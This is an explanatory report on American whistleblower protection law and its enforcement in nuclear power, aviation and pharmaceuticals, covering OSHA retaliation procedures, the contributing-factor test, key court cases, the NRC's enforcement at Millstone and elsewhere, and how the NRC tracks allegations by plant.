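# Whistleblowing precedents in nuclear power, aviation and pharmaceuticals

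## What does a whistleblower protection law consist of?

A whistleblower is a person who reports danger or wrongdoing inside an organisation to someone able to act on it, such as a supervisor, a government inspector or a member of Congress. Hazardous industries depend on whistleblowers because outside inspectors visit only occasionally, and the first person to notice a cracked weld or a forged test record is usually an employee. That employee risks retaliation, which means punishment for making a report, such as dismissal, demotion, harassment or transfer to a worse post. A whistleblower protection law forbids retaliation and offers a remedy to people who suffer it.

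The United States has no general whistleblower protection law for private companies. Congress has legislated subject by subject and left most of the casework to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), a Labor Department agency better known for inspecting workplaces. OSHA investigates retaliation complaints under about two dozen statutes, listed in its *Whistleblower Investigations Manual* (2022), on subjects including nuclear power, shipping containers and tax fraud. Section 211 of the Energy Reorganization Act covers nuclear workers and AIR21, a law passed in 2000, covers aviation workers, but no statute on the list covers the safety of medicines.

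The same question now arises for advanced AI, because employees of the companies that build it know things outsiders cannot see, and authorities rely most on insiders where regulation is thin, as Luskin argues in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*. No public body licenses those companies, so any protection for their employees would have to work without the kind of regulator that nuclear workers have.

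### Four jobs

A whistleblower protection law needs to do more than ban retaliation. It must also provide for someone to receive the report and investigate the hazard, such as a cracked weld. If the employer has retaliated, the law must provide for punishing the employer and compensating the whistleblower for any losses. These jobs call for different powers. Engineers can judge whether a weld is safe, but setting back wages is a job for a labour judge. American law therefore divides the jobs among several bodies.

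The division between punishing the employer and compensating the worker is clearest in nuclear power. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is a licensing authority, a public body whose permission a company needs to operate. Workers can take a safety concern to the NRC, which can investigate it. If the NRC finds that an employer retaliated, it can fine the company, suspend or revoke its licence, or refer the case to the Justice Department for prosecution. It cannot give the worker the job back or award lost pay. Only the Labor Department can do that, according to OSHA's *Investigator's Desk Aid to the Energy Reorganization Act (ERA) Whistleblower Protection Provision*, a guide for the agency's own staff. A worker who wants the company punished and also wants the job back therefore has to approach both agencies, and both may investigate the same dismissal.

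The law punishes the employer as well as compensating the worker because retaliation also affects the colleagues who see it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Freedom of Employees in the Nuclear Industry To Raise Safety Concerns* (1996) warns that when workers believe a colleague was retaliated against for a report, they may keep their own concerns to themselves. Paying one person, perhaps years later, does little to prevent that.

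In aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies aircraft, manufacturers, airlines and crews, handles safety hazards, and OSHA handles retaliation complaints. The airlines' trade association once asked that the FAA decide whether a worker's complaint concerned a safety violation before OSHA went any further. OSHA refused in its *Procedures for the Handling of Discrimination Complaints Under Section 519* (2003) and kept that decision for itself, so a worker's claim does not have to wait for the FAA. The FAA does administer the civil penalty for retaliation, which AIR21 originally capped at $1,000.

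Pharmaceuticals fit this scheme poorly. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves drugs and inspects their makers, so it can receive a report and investigate the danger, but no one is clearly responsible for the other two jobs. An employee who suffers retaliation has to find another law that covers the case, such as the one protecting people who report fraud at publicly traded companies, or the False Claims Act, which lets a private person sue on the government's behalf (a qui tam suit).

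| Job | Nuclear power | Aviation | Pharmaceuticals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receive the report | Employer, NRC | Employer, FAA | Employer, FDA |
| Investigate the hazard | Plant operator, NRC | FAA | FDA |
| Punish the employer for retaliation | NRC (fines, loss of licence) | FAA (civil penalty) | No dedicated body |
| Compensate the person | Labor Department | Labor Department | Labor Department or a court, if another law fits |

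OSHA's whistleblower investigators do not examine the reported hazard in any of these industries. Under a March 2026 directive, they may close a complaint as soon as it arrives if it describes a safety problem but no retaliation, and they direct the person to another agency if one could help.

### The contributing-factor test

Suppose an inspector at a factory that makes landing-gear parts for airliners finds that colleagues are signing off parts nobody has measured. She emails the quality manager, naming the production line and the dates. Three weeks later the company dismisses her, citing poor performance.

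To win under AIR21, she must show that her report was protected activity, that the company knew of or suspected it, that the company then took action against her that might discourage a reasonable employee from reporting, and that the report contributed to that action. Protected activity means the reports and refusals for which a law forbids retaliation. Under OSHA's *Investigator’s Desk Aid to the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform* (2026), her email qualifies if she sincerely believed that the sign-offs broke aviation rules and a reasonable person with her training could have believed it too. It can qualify even if she was wrong or didn't know which regulation applied, but it must be specific enough for someone to investigate. OSHA's nuclear guide gives the example of a janitor who refuses to enter parts of a power plant and will say only that it isn't safe, which is probably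 too vague to be protected. The law also would not protect the inspector if she complained about a rule she had deliberately broken herself, without any direction from her employer.

Knowledge can be hard to prove, because the human resources director who signed the dismissal letter may never have seen the email. But if the director acted on the advice of a quality manager who had seen it and resented it, the law treats the manager's knowledge and motive as the company's. Lawyers call this the cat's paw theory.

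Finally, the inspector must show that the email played some part in her dismissal, though it need not have been the main reason. Managers seldom put such a motive in writing, so the evidence is usually circumstantial. Her best evidence is that the dismissal came three weeks after the email, which counts for more if nothing happened in those weeks that would justify dismissal by itself. She can also point to hostile remarks about the email, a change in how her manager treated her, or a company explanation that keeps shifting.

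The company must then meet a higher standard of proof, showing by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. OSHA defines this standard as "highly probable or reasonably certain", whereas in most civil disputes a party need only show that its account is more likely than not.

Her performance record matters mostly at this point, and its dates matter more than its contents. If her appraisals were good until the email and the written warnings all came after it, the record helps her, because the warnings look like a pretext for dismissing her. If the company gave her a final warning for missed defects a month before the email, and had dismissed other inspectors at that stage, it will probably win, even if the quality manager was glad to see her go.

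The difficult case lies between those two. Her work really was poor, but the company has kept inspectors whose work was no better. Suppose the person deciding the case finds that the email played some part in her dismissal, but thinks it 60 per cent likely that the company would have dismissed her anyway. Under the general workplace-safety statute, the Occupational Safety and Health Act, she would lose, because she would have to prove that she would have kept her job if she had not made the report. Under the environmental statutes on OSHA's list, the report must be a substantial factor, and the employer avoids liability by showing that it would more likely than not have dismissed her anyway, so she would lose there too. Under the contributing-factor test she would win despite her poor work, because the company would have to show that the dismissal was "highly probable" without the report,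 and a 60 per cent chance is not enough.

Courts disagree about how small a part the whistleblower's report may play in the employer's decision. The leading case comes from finance. Trevor Murray sued the bank UBS for retaliation under the law for listed companies, which borrows its test from AIR21. In *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court held that a whistleblower need not prove "retaliatory intent", by which it meant something like hostility. Justice Sonia Sotomayor gave the example of an employer who moves a whistleblower to another post, honestly believing the person would be happier there, and can still be liable (Fisher Phillips, *SCOTUS Makes It Harder for Employers to Defend Against Whistleblower Retaliation Claims*).

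The case then went back to the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, Connecticut and Vermont. UBS challenged the trial judge's instruction to the jury that a contributing factor is one that tends to affect the decision in any way. In February 2025 the appeals court agreed that this definition was too loose, writing that the factor "must actually cause or help cause" the dismissal. The ruling threw out a $903,300 verdict and $1.77 million for legal bills, as Insurance Journal (2025) reported. According to Murray's petition to the Supreme Court, *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2025), eight appeals courts use the looser wording, though that is a party's own count. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 24 November 2025, according to the docket in SCOTUSblog's *Murray v. UBS Securities, LLC*, so the definition still depends on where the whistleblower works.

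The difference is probably small for the landing-gear inspector, because a dismissal three weeks after an email is evidence that the email led to the dismissal, which is what the stricter court requires. The stricter reading is more likely to hurt people who can show only that their report was the kind that annoys managers.

### From OSHA to the appeals court

The inspector first files a complaint with OSHA, in writing or by telephone, before the statute's deadline. OSHA then screens it, and the March 2026 directive lets staff close it without an interview if it is plainly late or falls outside OSHA's statutes. The person who filed it then has 15 days to object. OSHA's stated reason is that interviewing everyone had put "great strain" on its investigators as complaints and pending cases grew. The Alaska Department of Labor and Workforce Development's *Whistleblower Complaint Intake Closure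 Procedures* (2026) reproduces the directive in full.

If the complaint goes forward, OSHA asks the company for its side, gathers documents and witnesses, and checks the company's explanation against how it treated other employees. OSHA then decides whether there is reasonable cause to believe retaliation occurred, a somewhat lower standard than the inspector would have to meet at a hearing. It dismisses the complaint or issues findings with a preliminary order for relief.

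Either side has 30 days to object and ask for a hearing before a Labor Department administrative law judge, who considers the case afresh. OSHA normally takes no part, and its file does not automatically become evidence, so a whistleblower who persuaded OSHA has to prove the case again, this time against the company's lawyers. The loser can appeal to the department's Administrative Review Board, which may decline to take the case. The Secretary of Labor may review the board's decisions. The next appeal is to a federal appeals court.

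The main remedy is reinstatement, an order that the employer give the person the old job back. The person also gets back pay, which is the wages and benefits lost in the meantime, minus any earnings from other work. If the inspector made $90,000 a year, then spent one year out of work and another in a job paying $50,000, her back pay would be $130,000 before interest. If she can't return because the job no longer exists or relations have become unbearable, OSHA can instead order front pay, which covers the time she would reasonably need to find a comparable job. She can also recover damages for distress and losses such as the cost of her job search.

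The timing of reinstatement matters almost as much as whether the whistleblower wins it. Under AIR21, a company that objects to OSHA's findings must still offer the job back while the case continues, unless it obtains a separate order suspending that duty. Under Section 211, an objection suspends OSHA's whole order, including reinstatement.

Because the process has so many stages, a company that can wait has an advantage over a person without a salary. To counter this, Congress included a kick-out right in many of these statutes. It lets the employee take the claim to a federal district court and start again there if the Labor Department has not reached a final decision within a set time and the delay is not due to the employee's bad faith. OSHA puts the wait at 180 days for listed companies, 210 for most other statutes that have the right, including those for railways and food, and 365 for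 nuclear power. Murray's claim reached a jury this way. AIR21 has no kick-out right, so the landing-gear inspector must wait for the department's final decision.

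## What legal protection does a nuclear worker have?

American nuclear workers had no whistleblower law of their own until 1978. The best-known earlier case is that of Karen Silkwood, a laboratory technician at Kerr-McGee's plutonium fuel plant near Crescent, Oklahoma. In September 1974 she and two union colleagues told the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated the industry, about safety failures at the plant. She also began collecting evidence that someone was falsifying quality records. In early November tests found plutonium on her body and in her apartment. She died on 13 November when her car ran off the road as she drove to meet a *New York Times* reporter. The police concluded that she had fallen asleep. Her union suspected that another car had hit hers, and nobody found the papers that colleagues believed she was carrying.

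The Energy Reorganization Act had become law a month earlier. It replaced the Atomic Energy Commission with the NRC as regulator, but it did not protect workers in Silkwood's position. In November 1978 Congress added an employee-protection section (Section 210, renumbered 211 in 1992) that closely followed the wording of earlier environmental laws. It barred companies holding or seeking an NRC licence, and their contractors, from punishing an employee for starting a proceeding under the nuclear safety laws, testifying in one or helping with one. It also protected employees who helped with any other "action to carry out the purposes" of those laws. A worker who suffered retaliation had 30 days to complain to the Labor Department.

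In 1982 the NRC issued its own rule, 10 CFR 50.7 (*Employee protection*). It prohibits discrimination, the nuclear rules' word for retaliation, which it defines as dismissal or any other action relating to an employee's pay, terms, conditions or privileges of employment. Because retaliation breaches NRC regulations, the NRC can act against a company for dismissing a whistleblower much as it would for neglecting a safety valve. The rule does not give the worker compensation or reinstatement.

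### Reports that never leave the company

Most workers who find a defect tell a supervisor, but the 1978 wording left unclear whether a memo to a supervisor was an "action to carry out the purposes" of a federal statute.

Two appeals courts gave opposite answers in cases about quality inspectors, whose job is to find and write up defects. In *Brown & Root v. Donovan* (1984), a contractor had dismissed an inspector at the Comanche Peak plant in Texas. The Fifth Circuit held that the section protected only employees who had been in contact with the government, because the other acts on the list all involved official proceedings. In *Kansas Gas & Electric v. Brock* (1985), the Tenth Circuit protected an inspector at the Wolf Creek plant in Kansas. It followed a 1984 Ninth Circuit decision, which had reasoned that the NRC's safety system relies on inspectors inside the plants and cannot work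 if employers may dismiss them for finding problems.

The Fifth Circuit had a fair argument from the statute's text, but its reading produced an odd result. An inspector in Texas who followed company procedure and reported a bad weld to the boss had no protection, while one who bypassed the boss and telephoned the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) did. Yet the NRC itself expects employees who come to it to tell their employer first or at the same time.

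The Supreme Court declined to hear the Kansas case in 1986, and the Secretary of Labor continued to treat internal reports as protected. Congress settled the matter in October 1992 by adding three kinds of protected activity. An employee may notify the employer of an alleged violation, may refuse to take part in an unlawful practice after pointing out the illegality to the employer, and may testify before Congress or in any federal or state proceeding about the nuclear safety laws. The amendment covered only nuclear workers. The Department of Labor's *Legislative History of the Energy Reorganization Act, 42 U.S.C. § 5851* (1992), a marked-up text of the changes with notes by staff of the department's judges, says that whether internal reports were protected remained an open question under other laws, such as the Clean Air Act.

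### The present terms

Congress changed much else in 1992 and added to the section again in 2005. The current text is *Employee protection* in the U.S. Code.

| | 1978 | 1992 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employers covered | NRC licensees, applicants and their contractors | Adds licensees of states that regulate nuclear materials by agreement with the NRC, and many Energy Department contractors | Adds the NRC, its contractors and the Energy Department |
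| Reports to the employer only | Courts disagreed | Protected | No change |
| Deadline for complaining | 30 days | 180 days | No change |
| Test | Left to the courts | Contributing factor | No change |
| Move to federal court | No | No | After one year |

The new contributing-factor test replaced one that the Labor Department had borrowed from *Mt. Healthy v. Doyle*, a 1977 Supreme Court case about a teacher who lost his job after publicly criticising a school policy. Under *Mt. Healthy*, the employee had to prove that the protected act was a "motivating factor", and the employer could still win by showing that it would more likely than not have done the same without it. The new test eased the worker's burden and raised the employer's to clear and convincing evidence. Aviation workers got the same test eight years later.

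In return, Congress limited when the Labor Department can investigate employers. The department must now dismiss a complaint without investigating unless the worker makes an initial showing that the report contributed to the punishment. Even then, it cannot investigate if the employer proves, to the higher standard, that it would have acted the same way without the report. Representative William Ford of Michigan told the House that the initial showing was meant to reduce frivolous claims.

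The case of Carolyn Larry, a constituent of Ford's, explains another of the changes. Larry had complained of retaliation by the utility Detroit Edison, and a Labor Department judge recommended a decision in her favour in October 1986. The Secretary of Labor did not order relief until June 1991, though the statute gives the department 30 days to investigate and 90 days to issue an order. Since 1992, once a judge has found for the worker after a hearing, the Secretary must order reinstatement and back pay immediately, before the final decision. Compensation for other losses must still wait for that decision.

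That helps only people who have already had their hearing. For everyone else, the remedy for delay is the kick-out right, which Congress added in 2005.

A worker who wins can receive reinstatement, back pay, damages, and the cost of lawyers and expert witnesses. The employer must also take steps to end the violation. The Labor Department cannot award punitive damages, which are meant to punish the wrongdoer and can far exceed the worker's losses.

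### Claims under state law

Many states let dismissed employees sue for punitive damages, and often give them years to file. Until 1990, it was unclear whether nuclear workers could use those laws, because the federal government has sole control of nuclear safety and federal law overrides state law in such fields.

Vera English worked in a laboratory at General Electric's nuclear fuel plant in Wilmington, North Carolina. She complained to the company and the NRC that colleagues were leaving uranium spills on the work tables. When nothing changed, she marked the contamination on one table with red tape instead of cleaning it, and days later showed her supervisor that it was still there. General Electric accused her of knowingly failing to clean up contamination, moved her to other work and fired her in 1984. A Labor Department judge found that the company had retaliated, but the Secretary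 of Labor threw the case out because English had filed her complaint more than 30 days after learning of the company's decision, though within 30 days of her last day at work.

English then sued for emotional distress under North Carolina law, and General Electric argued that the federal statute displaced such claims. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected that defence in *English v. General Electric* (1990). It relied partly on its 1984 ruling in the suit that Silkwood's family brought against Kerr-McGee over her plutonium contamination after she died. In that case, the Court held that federal control of nuclear safety did not prevent a jury from awarding punitive damages under state law. In 1990, it reasoned that a claim like English's had too little direct effect on how companies manage radiation to intrude on the area reserved for federal regulation.

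General Electric also argued that state claims would undermine the federal scheme, because the section denies protection to employees who deliberately cause a safety violation and sets a short deadline meant to bring hazards to light quickly. The Court replied that the judge had found no deliberate violation by English. It added that many whistleblowers suffer retaliation because they have already gone to a federal agency, so the government knows about the hazard before anyone files a claim. Congress confirmed the result in 1992 by adding a clause that preserves workers' other rights under federal and state law.

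How much this helps a worker depends on the state. New Jersey has a strong statute, and a jury there awarded $2.1 million to the former finance chief of the nuclear company Holtec, as reported in Law360's *Ex-Holtec CFO Wins $2.1M Verdict On Whistleblower Claim*. He had objected to statements in a document for a potential investor, a kind of report that Section 211 does not protect.

### What the NRC does with an allegation

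The Labor Department and the state courts can award the worker compensation, while the NRC's procedure deals with the company and the people who run it.

Suppose a radiation technician who works for a contractor at a reactor reports that colleagues are copying last week's readings into this week's log. A month later the contractor fires her. She calls the NRC and makes two allegations, one about the log and one about her firing.

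The NRC handles a worker's allegation that a log was false separately from her complaint about being dismissed. Under an NRC directive of January 2024, staff must document each allegation, assign it for evaluation and respond immediately if it raises an urgent safety issue. The NRC may not delay action on a substantial hazard because she has also complained to the Labor Department. If the Labor Department later decides that her dismissal was lawful, the NRC may not count that against her when it judges whether the log was false. Staff must also protect her identity where they can. They can do so when investigating the log, but they can hardly ask a company why it dismissed her without naming her.

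The NRC's *Allegation Program Annual Trends Report* describes the initial test the agency applies to the dismissal. The technician must supply facts that point to essentially the same four things the landing-gear inspector has to prove under AIR21. Those facts need only support a reasonable inference, but fewer than half of such claims about reactors pass the test.

If hers does, the NRC offers mediation before it investigates. The technician and the contractor try to reach a settlement with a mediator's help, and either may refuse. This is the only point in the NRC's procedure where she might get money or her job back, though only by agreement with the contractor. According to an NRC brochure, the agency's lawyers review the settlement only to make sure it does not stop the employee from engaging in protected activity. If it does not, the NRC drops the retaliation claim without investigating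 it. The NRC treats a settlement the parties reach by themselves the same way, provided it receives a copy before its investigation begins.

A quick settlement may be the best outcome for the technician, but it leaves open whether the contractor punished her for the report, and her colleagues may never learn that the contractor paid. The NRC still regards early mediation as good for workers' willingness to raise concerns, partly because it avoids long litigation.

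The NRC added paragraph (f) to Rule 50.7 in 1990. Joseph Macktal, an electrician at Comanche Peak, had settled a retaliation case with Brown & Root on terms that restricted his giving evidence about the plant. Paragraph (f) prohibits any agreement about employment, including the settlement of a Section 211 complaint, that would "prohibit, restrict, or otherwise discourage" an employee from protected activity such as giving the NRC information. A company can still pay a worker to drop a claim and keep the sum confidential, but it cannot buy the worker's silence about the plant. The word "discourage" extends the ban to clauses that never mention the NRC but would make a cautious person hesitate to call it.

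If there is no settlement, the NRC's Office of Investigations can take up the case, and an investigation may last a year. The NRC prioritizes cases by their apparent merit and their importance relative to its other investigations, and it can proceed while the Labor Department considers the same dismissal. The technician should not wait for the result. Her call to the NRC does not count as a complaint to the Labor Department, and if she does not file one within 180 days, she will probably lose her right to the federal remedy, even if the NRC later finds that the contractor retaliated.

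### Fines, orders and bans

Before the NRC decides on a penalty, it usually gives the company a chance to answer the findings at a conference. It then grades the violation from Severity Level I, the most serious, to Level IV. It has traditionally graded retaliation partly by the rank of the person responsible, so a dismissal ordered by a senior executive counts as more serious than the same dismissal ordered by a first-line supervisor. Levels I to III bring a formal notice of violation and possibly a fine (Morgan Lewis, *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions*, 2026).

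The maximum fine in 2026 is $372,240 per violation per day, according to PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulator Freezes Fines Despite Inflation in 2026* (2026). That is far more than AIR21's initial $1,000, but a 1,000-megawatt reactor selling its output at $40 per megawatt-hour earns as much in a little over nine hours. The NRC can also issue orders that change, suspend or revoke the licence. The company may instead negotiate a settlement with the NRC in a second kind of mediation that does not include the worker. According to the NRC's *Enforcement Manual Change Notice* (2026), one of the agency's aims in these talks is to secure wider corrective action than it would expect from ordinary enforcement.

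Rule 50.7 binds employers, but a manager who knowingly dismisses someone for a safety report can be held personally responsible under 10 CFR 50.5, the rule on deliberate misconduct. It forbids any employee of a licensee or contractor to deliberately cause a licensee to break NRC rules. The NRC can issue the manager a notice of violation or ban them from licensed nuclear work for a fixed period or permanently. A ban is likely to worry a manager more than a fine paid by the company, because it can end a career in an industry where almost every employer needs a licence.

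The contractor that dismissed the technician holds no licence, but Rule 50.7 applies to it directly. The NRC can also act against the plant's operator, which remains responsible for how its contractors treat their staff. The NRC considers how closely the operator supervised the contractor, whether it could have prevented the retaliation, and what it did on learning of the complaint. An operator that does its own investigation and gets the technician her job back is in a better position than one that leaves the matter to the contractor.

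The NRC can amend these rules itself, but only Congress can take away the worker's claim to reinstatement and back pay under Section 211. In March 2026 the agency extended a parallel rule to employers licensed under its new regulations for advanced reactors. Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* describes the agency's July proposal to rewrite much of its licensing rulebook, including parts of the chapter that contains Rule 50.7.

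### The case against the Tennessee Valley Authority

The NRC's power to punish depends on what counts as retaliation, and a case against the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federally owned utility, showed how narrow the definition can be. A TVA manager complained that employees on the nuclear licensing staff were creating a hostile work environment, and TVA's lawyers investigated. TVA put one of the employees, from the Sequoyah plant, on paid leave, and he then resigned. TVA dismissed another.

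In 2020 the NRC proposed fining TVA more than $600,000. An executive had told the agency that he dismissed the second employee for being "disrespectful" to the manager. According to the *Nuclear Employer Alert*, which reproduces part of the NRC's reasoning, the evidence of disrespect included concerns she had raised about a chilled work environment in an interview with TVA's lawyers. The NRC uses that term for a workplace where a group of employees has become unwilling to report concerns. The evidence also included her telling the executive that she feared reprisal from the manager. On the NRC staff's account, TVA had treated her protected reports as misconduct.

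The staff also argued that the manager's complaint and the investigation were acts of retaliation, because they could have dissuaded a reasonable worker from raising concerns. TVA contested this before an NRC licensing board, a panel of judges within the agency. The board ruled that the staff had used the wrong standard, and it threw out those charges. It also rejected the view that paid leave is always an adverse action, according to Pillsbury's *NRC Rescinds Entire Enforcement Action Against TVA*. The NRC then withdrew the whole case, including the part about the employee's dismissal.

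A licensing board's ruling does not bind the NRC in later cases. But when OSHA examines a complaint, it does ask whether the employer's action might discourage a reasonable employee from reporting. Under the board's reading, a worker could win compensation from the Labor Department for treatment that the NRC has no power to punish.

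## How does the nuclear regulator check whether workers feel free to speak?

When a worker is dismissed, some colleagues will decide to keep quiet long before the NRC finishes investigating, even if the dismissal was lawful. Since the mid-1990s the NRC has therefore tried to assess whole workplaces as well as individual dismissals. It looks for what it calls a safety-conscious work environment, where employees feel free to raise concerns and see them dealt with.

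The idea came from a review that began in July 1993, when the NRC faced questions about how well it protected people who brought it concerns. A staff team consulted companies, other agencies, the public and former whistleblowers, and published its report, NUREG-1499, in January 1994. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment* (1997), a notice asking for public comment, quotes the team's view that the perception of retaliation "may be more important than whether discrimination actually occurred" in setting the tone of a workplace.

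If the team was right, fines for retaliation are not enough, because Rule 50.7 does not cover cases where a department's members think reporting is risky because of a dismissal they misread, a manager's temper or a rumour.

The team's most concrete proposal was a "holding period". A company would keep paying salary and benefits to an employee who complained of retaliation while it looked into the complaint. If the employee then went to the Labor Department within two weeks of the company's decision, the pay would continue until the department's investigators made their first finding. The employee would be paid before anyone decided who was right, and colleagues would not see someone lose an income straight after making a report. The team also wanted senior NRC officials to write to the company in such cases, asking what it intended to do. The commissioners who head the NRC rejected the letters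 and let each company choose whether to adopt the holding period.

### Millstone

While the NRC was considering these recommendations, events at Millstone, a three-reactor plant in Connecticut run by Northeast Utilities, made the case for them much stronger. The NRC had already fined the company $100,000 in 1993 over its treatment of Paul Blanch, an engineer who had reported unreliable reactor instruments. The fine covered only his case and did little to change how the company treated the next engineer who found a problem.

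That engineer was George Galatis. In 1992, while checking a part for the system that cools the spent-fuel pool at Unit 1, the oldest reactor, he noticed that the crew moved the entire core into the pool at each refuelling. The safety analysis behind the licence assumed that they would normally move about a third of it. They also began too soon after shutdown, when the fuel was at its hottest. If the cooling had failed with that much hot fuel in the pool, the water could have boiled. Galatis's managers disputed the problem for more than a year. He took it to the NRC, whose staff had known of the practice for years without objecting, and in August 1995 he petitioned the agency to act against the licence.

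*Time* magazine put the story on its cover in March 1996. Unit 1 was already down for refuelling, and the other two reactors had also shut by the end of that month as inspectors found more places where the plant did not match its licence. In June the NRC placed Millstone in the lowest category of its watch list, so no reactor there could restart without a vote of the commissioners.

The NRC had also set up a Millstone Independent Review Group to examine how Northeast Utilities, and the NRC itself, had handled employees' concerns. The group reported in September 1996 that managers had been intolerant of dissent for years. On 24 October the NRC ordered the company to produce a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation, and to hire an outside organisation, acceptable to the NRC, to oversee the plan. The company chose Little Harbor Consultants, which interviewed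 staff, watched how managers dealt with concerns and reported to both the NRC and the company.

In December 1997 the NRC proposed a fine of $2.1 million, then the largest in its history, mostly for engineering and operating failures. The shutdown cost the company far more, since Unit 3 stood idle for more than two years. To restart it, Northeast Utilities had to show that employees were willing to raise concerns and that the reactor matched its licence, with a second outside contractor checking the work on the licence. The commissioners let Unit 3 restart in the summer of 1998 and Unit 2 the following spring. The company closed Unit 1 permanently. The order for outside oversight ended in 1999.

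### The 1996 policy statement

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) issued a draft of its policy early in 1995 and published the final version in May 1996, two months after the *Time* cover. In it, the NRC wrote that employees should be free, "and feel free", to raise concerns with their managers and with the agency. Rule 50.7 and Section 211 deal with whether workers are free to report, but whether they feel free depends mostly on how their managers behave, and the NRC addressed most of the statement to managers.

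Managers should review each concern promptly, rank it by its importance to safety, fix what needs fixing and tell the person who raised it what happened. They should train supervisors, partly to keep them from seeing employees who go over their heads as troublemakers. The NRC also thought that when a company is cutting costs, workers may suspect that supervisors don't want to hear about problems that would be expensive to fix or would delay the schedule. Companies should survey their own staff and consider rewarding ideas that improve safety, including those that save no money.

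Some workers will never be comfortable taking a problem to their boss, even in a well-run plant. For them, the NRC suggested a channel outside the normal chain of command, such as an open-door policy, an ombudsman, the quality assurance group or an employee concerns program. A concerns program is an office, separate from the employee's managers, that investigates reports and can keep the person's name confidential.

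If someone alleges retaliation, senior managers should make sure that the right people review the facts and reconsider the punishment. If the company concludes that the punishment was justified, it may need to tell the person's colleagues and explain why, as far as privacy allows. This advice follows from the review team's point about perception, since a fair dismissal can silence people as effectively as an unfair one if nobody explains it.

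Private citizens and industry both objected to the draft, and the NRC met twice with the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's lobby, which submitted its own rewrite. Some commenters thought the draft would discourage workers from coming to the NRC, because it said that going to the NRC would not normally excuse them from informing their employer. The NRC deleted that sentence. It still expected workers to inform their employer, but warned companies that it would look closely at any case in which they punished someone for not doing so.

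Other commenters asked why the NRC needed a policy when it could prosecute companies that retaliated. It replied, in effect, that prosecution is a poor way to change a workplace because the most effective improvements come from inside the company. Commenters also questioned whether concerns programs did any good, and said the draft was too prescriptive about them and about senior managers' role in individual cases. The NRC clarified that the programs were optional and that senior managers did not have to handle cases themselves, only make sure someone resolved them properly. The holding period stayed in the text as an option for companies.

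The strongest legal objection was that the NRC was imposing new requirements without following the procedure for making them. A federal agency normally has to propose a binding rule formally and take comments on it, and the NRC's Backfit Rule also requires it to justify new demands on plants that already hold licences. The agency avoided the problem by stating that its expectations "do not establish new requirements". It can still punish a company for retaliation, and may treat retaliation as evidence that the company has neglected its work environment, but a company does not break any rule merely because its employees are afraid to speak.

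### Why no rule followed

In a February 1997 notice, the NRC said that the Millstone review and allegation data from across the industry suggested that not all companies were following the policy. So it proposed to define a safety-conscious work environment, list the signs that one was deteriorating, and set out in advance what the agency might do in response. The possible measures included ordering a company to set up a concerns program, commission an independent survey, accept outside oversight like that it had imposed at Millstone, or adopt a holding period.

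The NRC made a decent case for putting all this into a regulation. A rule would tie the state of the workplace to the company's fitness to operate the plant. Its detailed requirements would apply only to companies that fell short, so it would barely affect well-run plants. A company that received an order under a published standard would also find it harder to argue that the NRC had singled it out.

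In the same notice, however, the agency admitted that judging a work environment is "highly subjective". Suppose inspectors interview 40 people in a maintenance department and 15 say they would hesitate to report a problem. Whether that breaks a rule depends on how the inspectors worded the question, what the 15 were afraid of, and how many people in any maintenance department would hesitate. The company could contest each of these points at a hearing. The Tennessee Valley Authority later contested a case about paid leave, which is more definite than a work environment.

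The 1997 idea did not become a regulation. NRC staff returned to it after a task group formed in 2000 had reviewed how the agency handled retaliation cases, and they recommended a rule on oversight of the work environment. According to the NRC's *Sanctions for Discrimination Against Employees Who Raise Safety Concerns*, the commissioners rejected the recommendation on 26 March 2003 and told the staff to write guidance on best practice instead. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, had petitioned in 1999 for a narrower rule requiring companies to train supervisors in their duties under the employee-protection regulations. The NRC denied the petition in April 2004.

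The following year, the NRC's *Guidance for Establishing and Maintaining a Safety Conscious Work Environment* (2005) recommended much the same training that the petitioners had wanted to make compulsory. It also recommended surveys, recognition for employees who raise concerns, and habits for managers such as being available on the plant floor and protecting the identity of people who report. Its summary describes a safety-conscious work environment as something companies are expected to maintain, "although not required by regulation". Because the guidance required no action, the staff did not have to justify it under the Backfit Rule. The NRC also said that its inspectors would keep assessing plants with their existing methods and would not use the new guidance.

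### How the NRC finds a chilled workplace

The NRC first counts the allegations it receives about each plant, paying particular attention to those from on-site sources. These are current and former employees, contractors and anonymous callers, whom it assumes to be workers. An unusually large number may mean that people are afraid to report problems internally, or that they have done so without result.

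Bigger sites produce more allegations, so the NRC adjusts for size. In 2024 the median operating site had three allegations from onsite sources. The NRC looks more closely at a one-reactor site with more than 2.25 times the median (at least seven allegations that year), a two-reactor site with more than three times (at least ten) and a three-reactor site with more than 4.5 times (at least fourteen). A site with few reactors but an unusually large or small workforce can fall under a different multiple. Two sites exceeded their thresholds in 2024, Saint Lucie in Florida with 20 allegations and Quad Cities in Illinois with 11.

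The NRC's *Reactor Allegations by CY Received* updates the allegation counts up to September 2026 and slightly revises those for 2024. Palisades, a plant in Michigan, has had more allegations in 2026 than any other U.S. reactor site.

| Allegations from onsite sources | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (to September) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palisades | 1 | 1 | 3 | 8 | 12 |
| Saint Lucie | 5 | 4 | 21 | 3 | 2 |
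| Quad Cities | 1 | 3 | 11 | 3 | 3 |
| Millstone | 3 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The number of allegations the NRC receives is hard to interpret on its own. It can rise because a plant has brought in hundreds of contractors. At the two newest reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, the NRC received 38 allegations in 2021, with construction under way, and four in 2024. A low count may mean that nothing is wrong or that nobody dares to call. In 1997 the NRC suggested reading several signs together. For example, if technical allegations to the NRC go up while use of the company's own concerns program goes down, workers are probably taking their concerns to the NRC instead of the company, rather than finding more problems.

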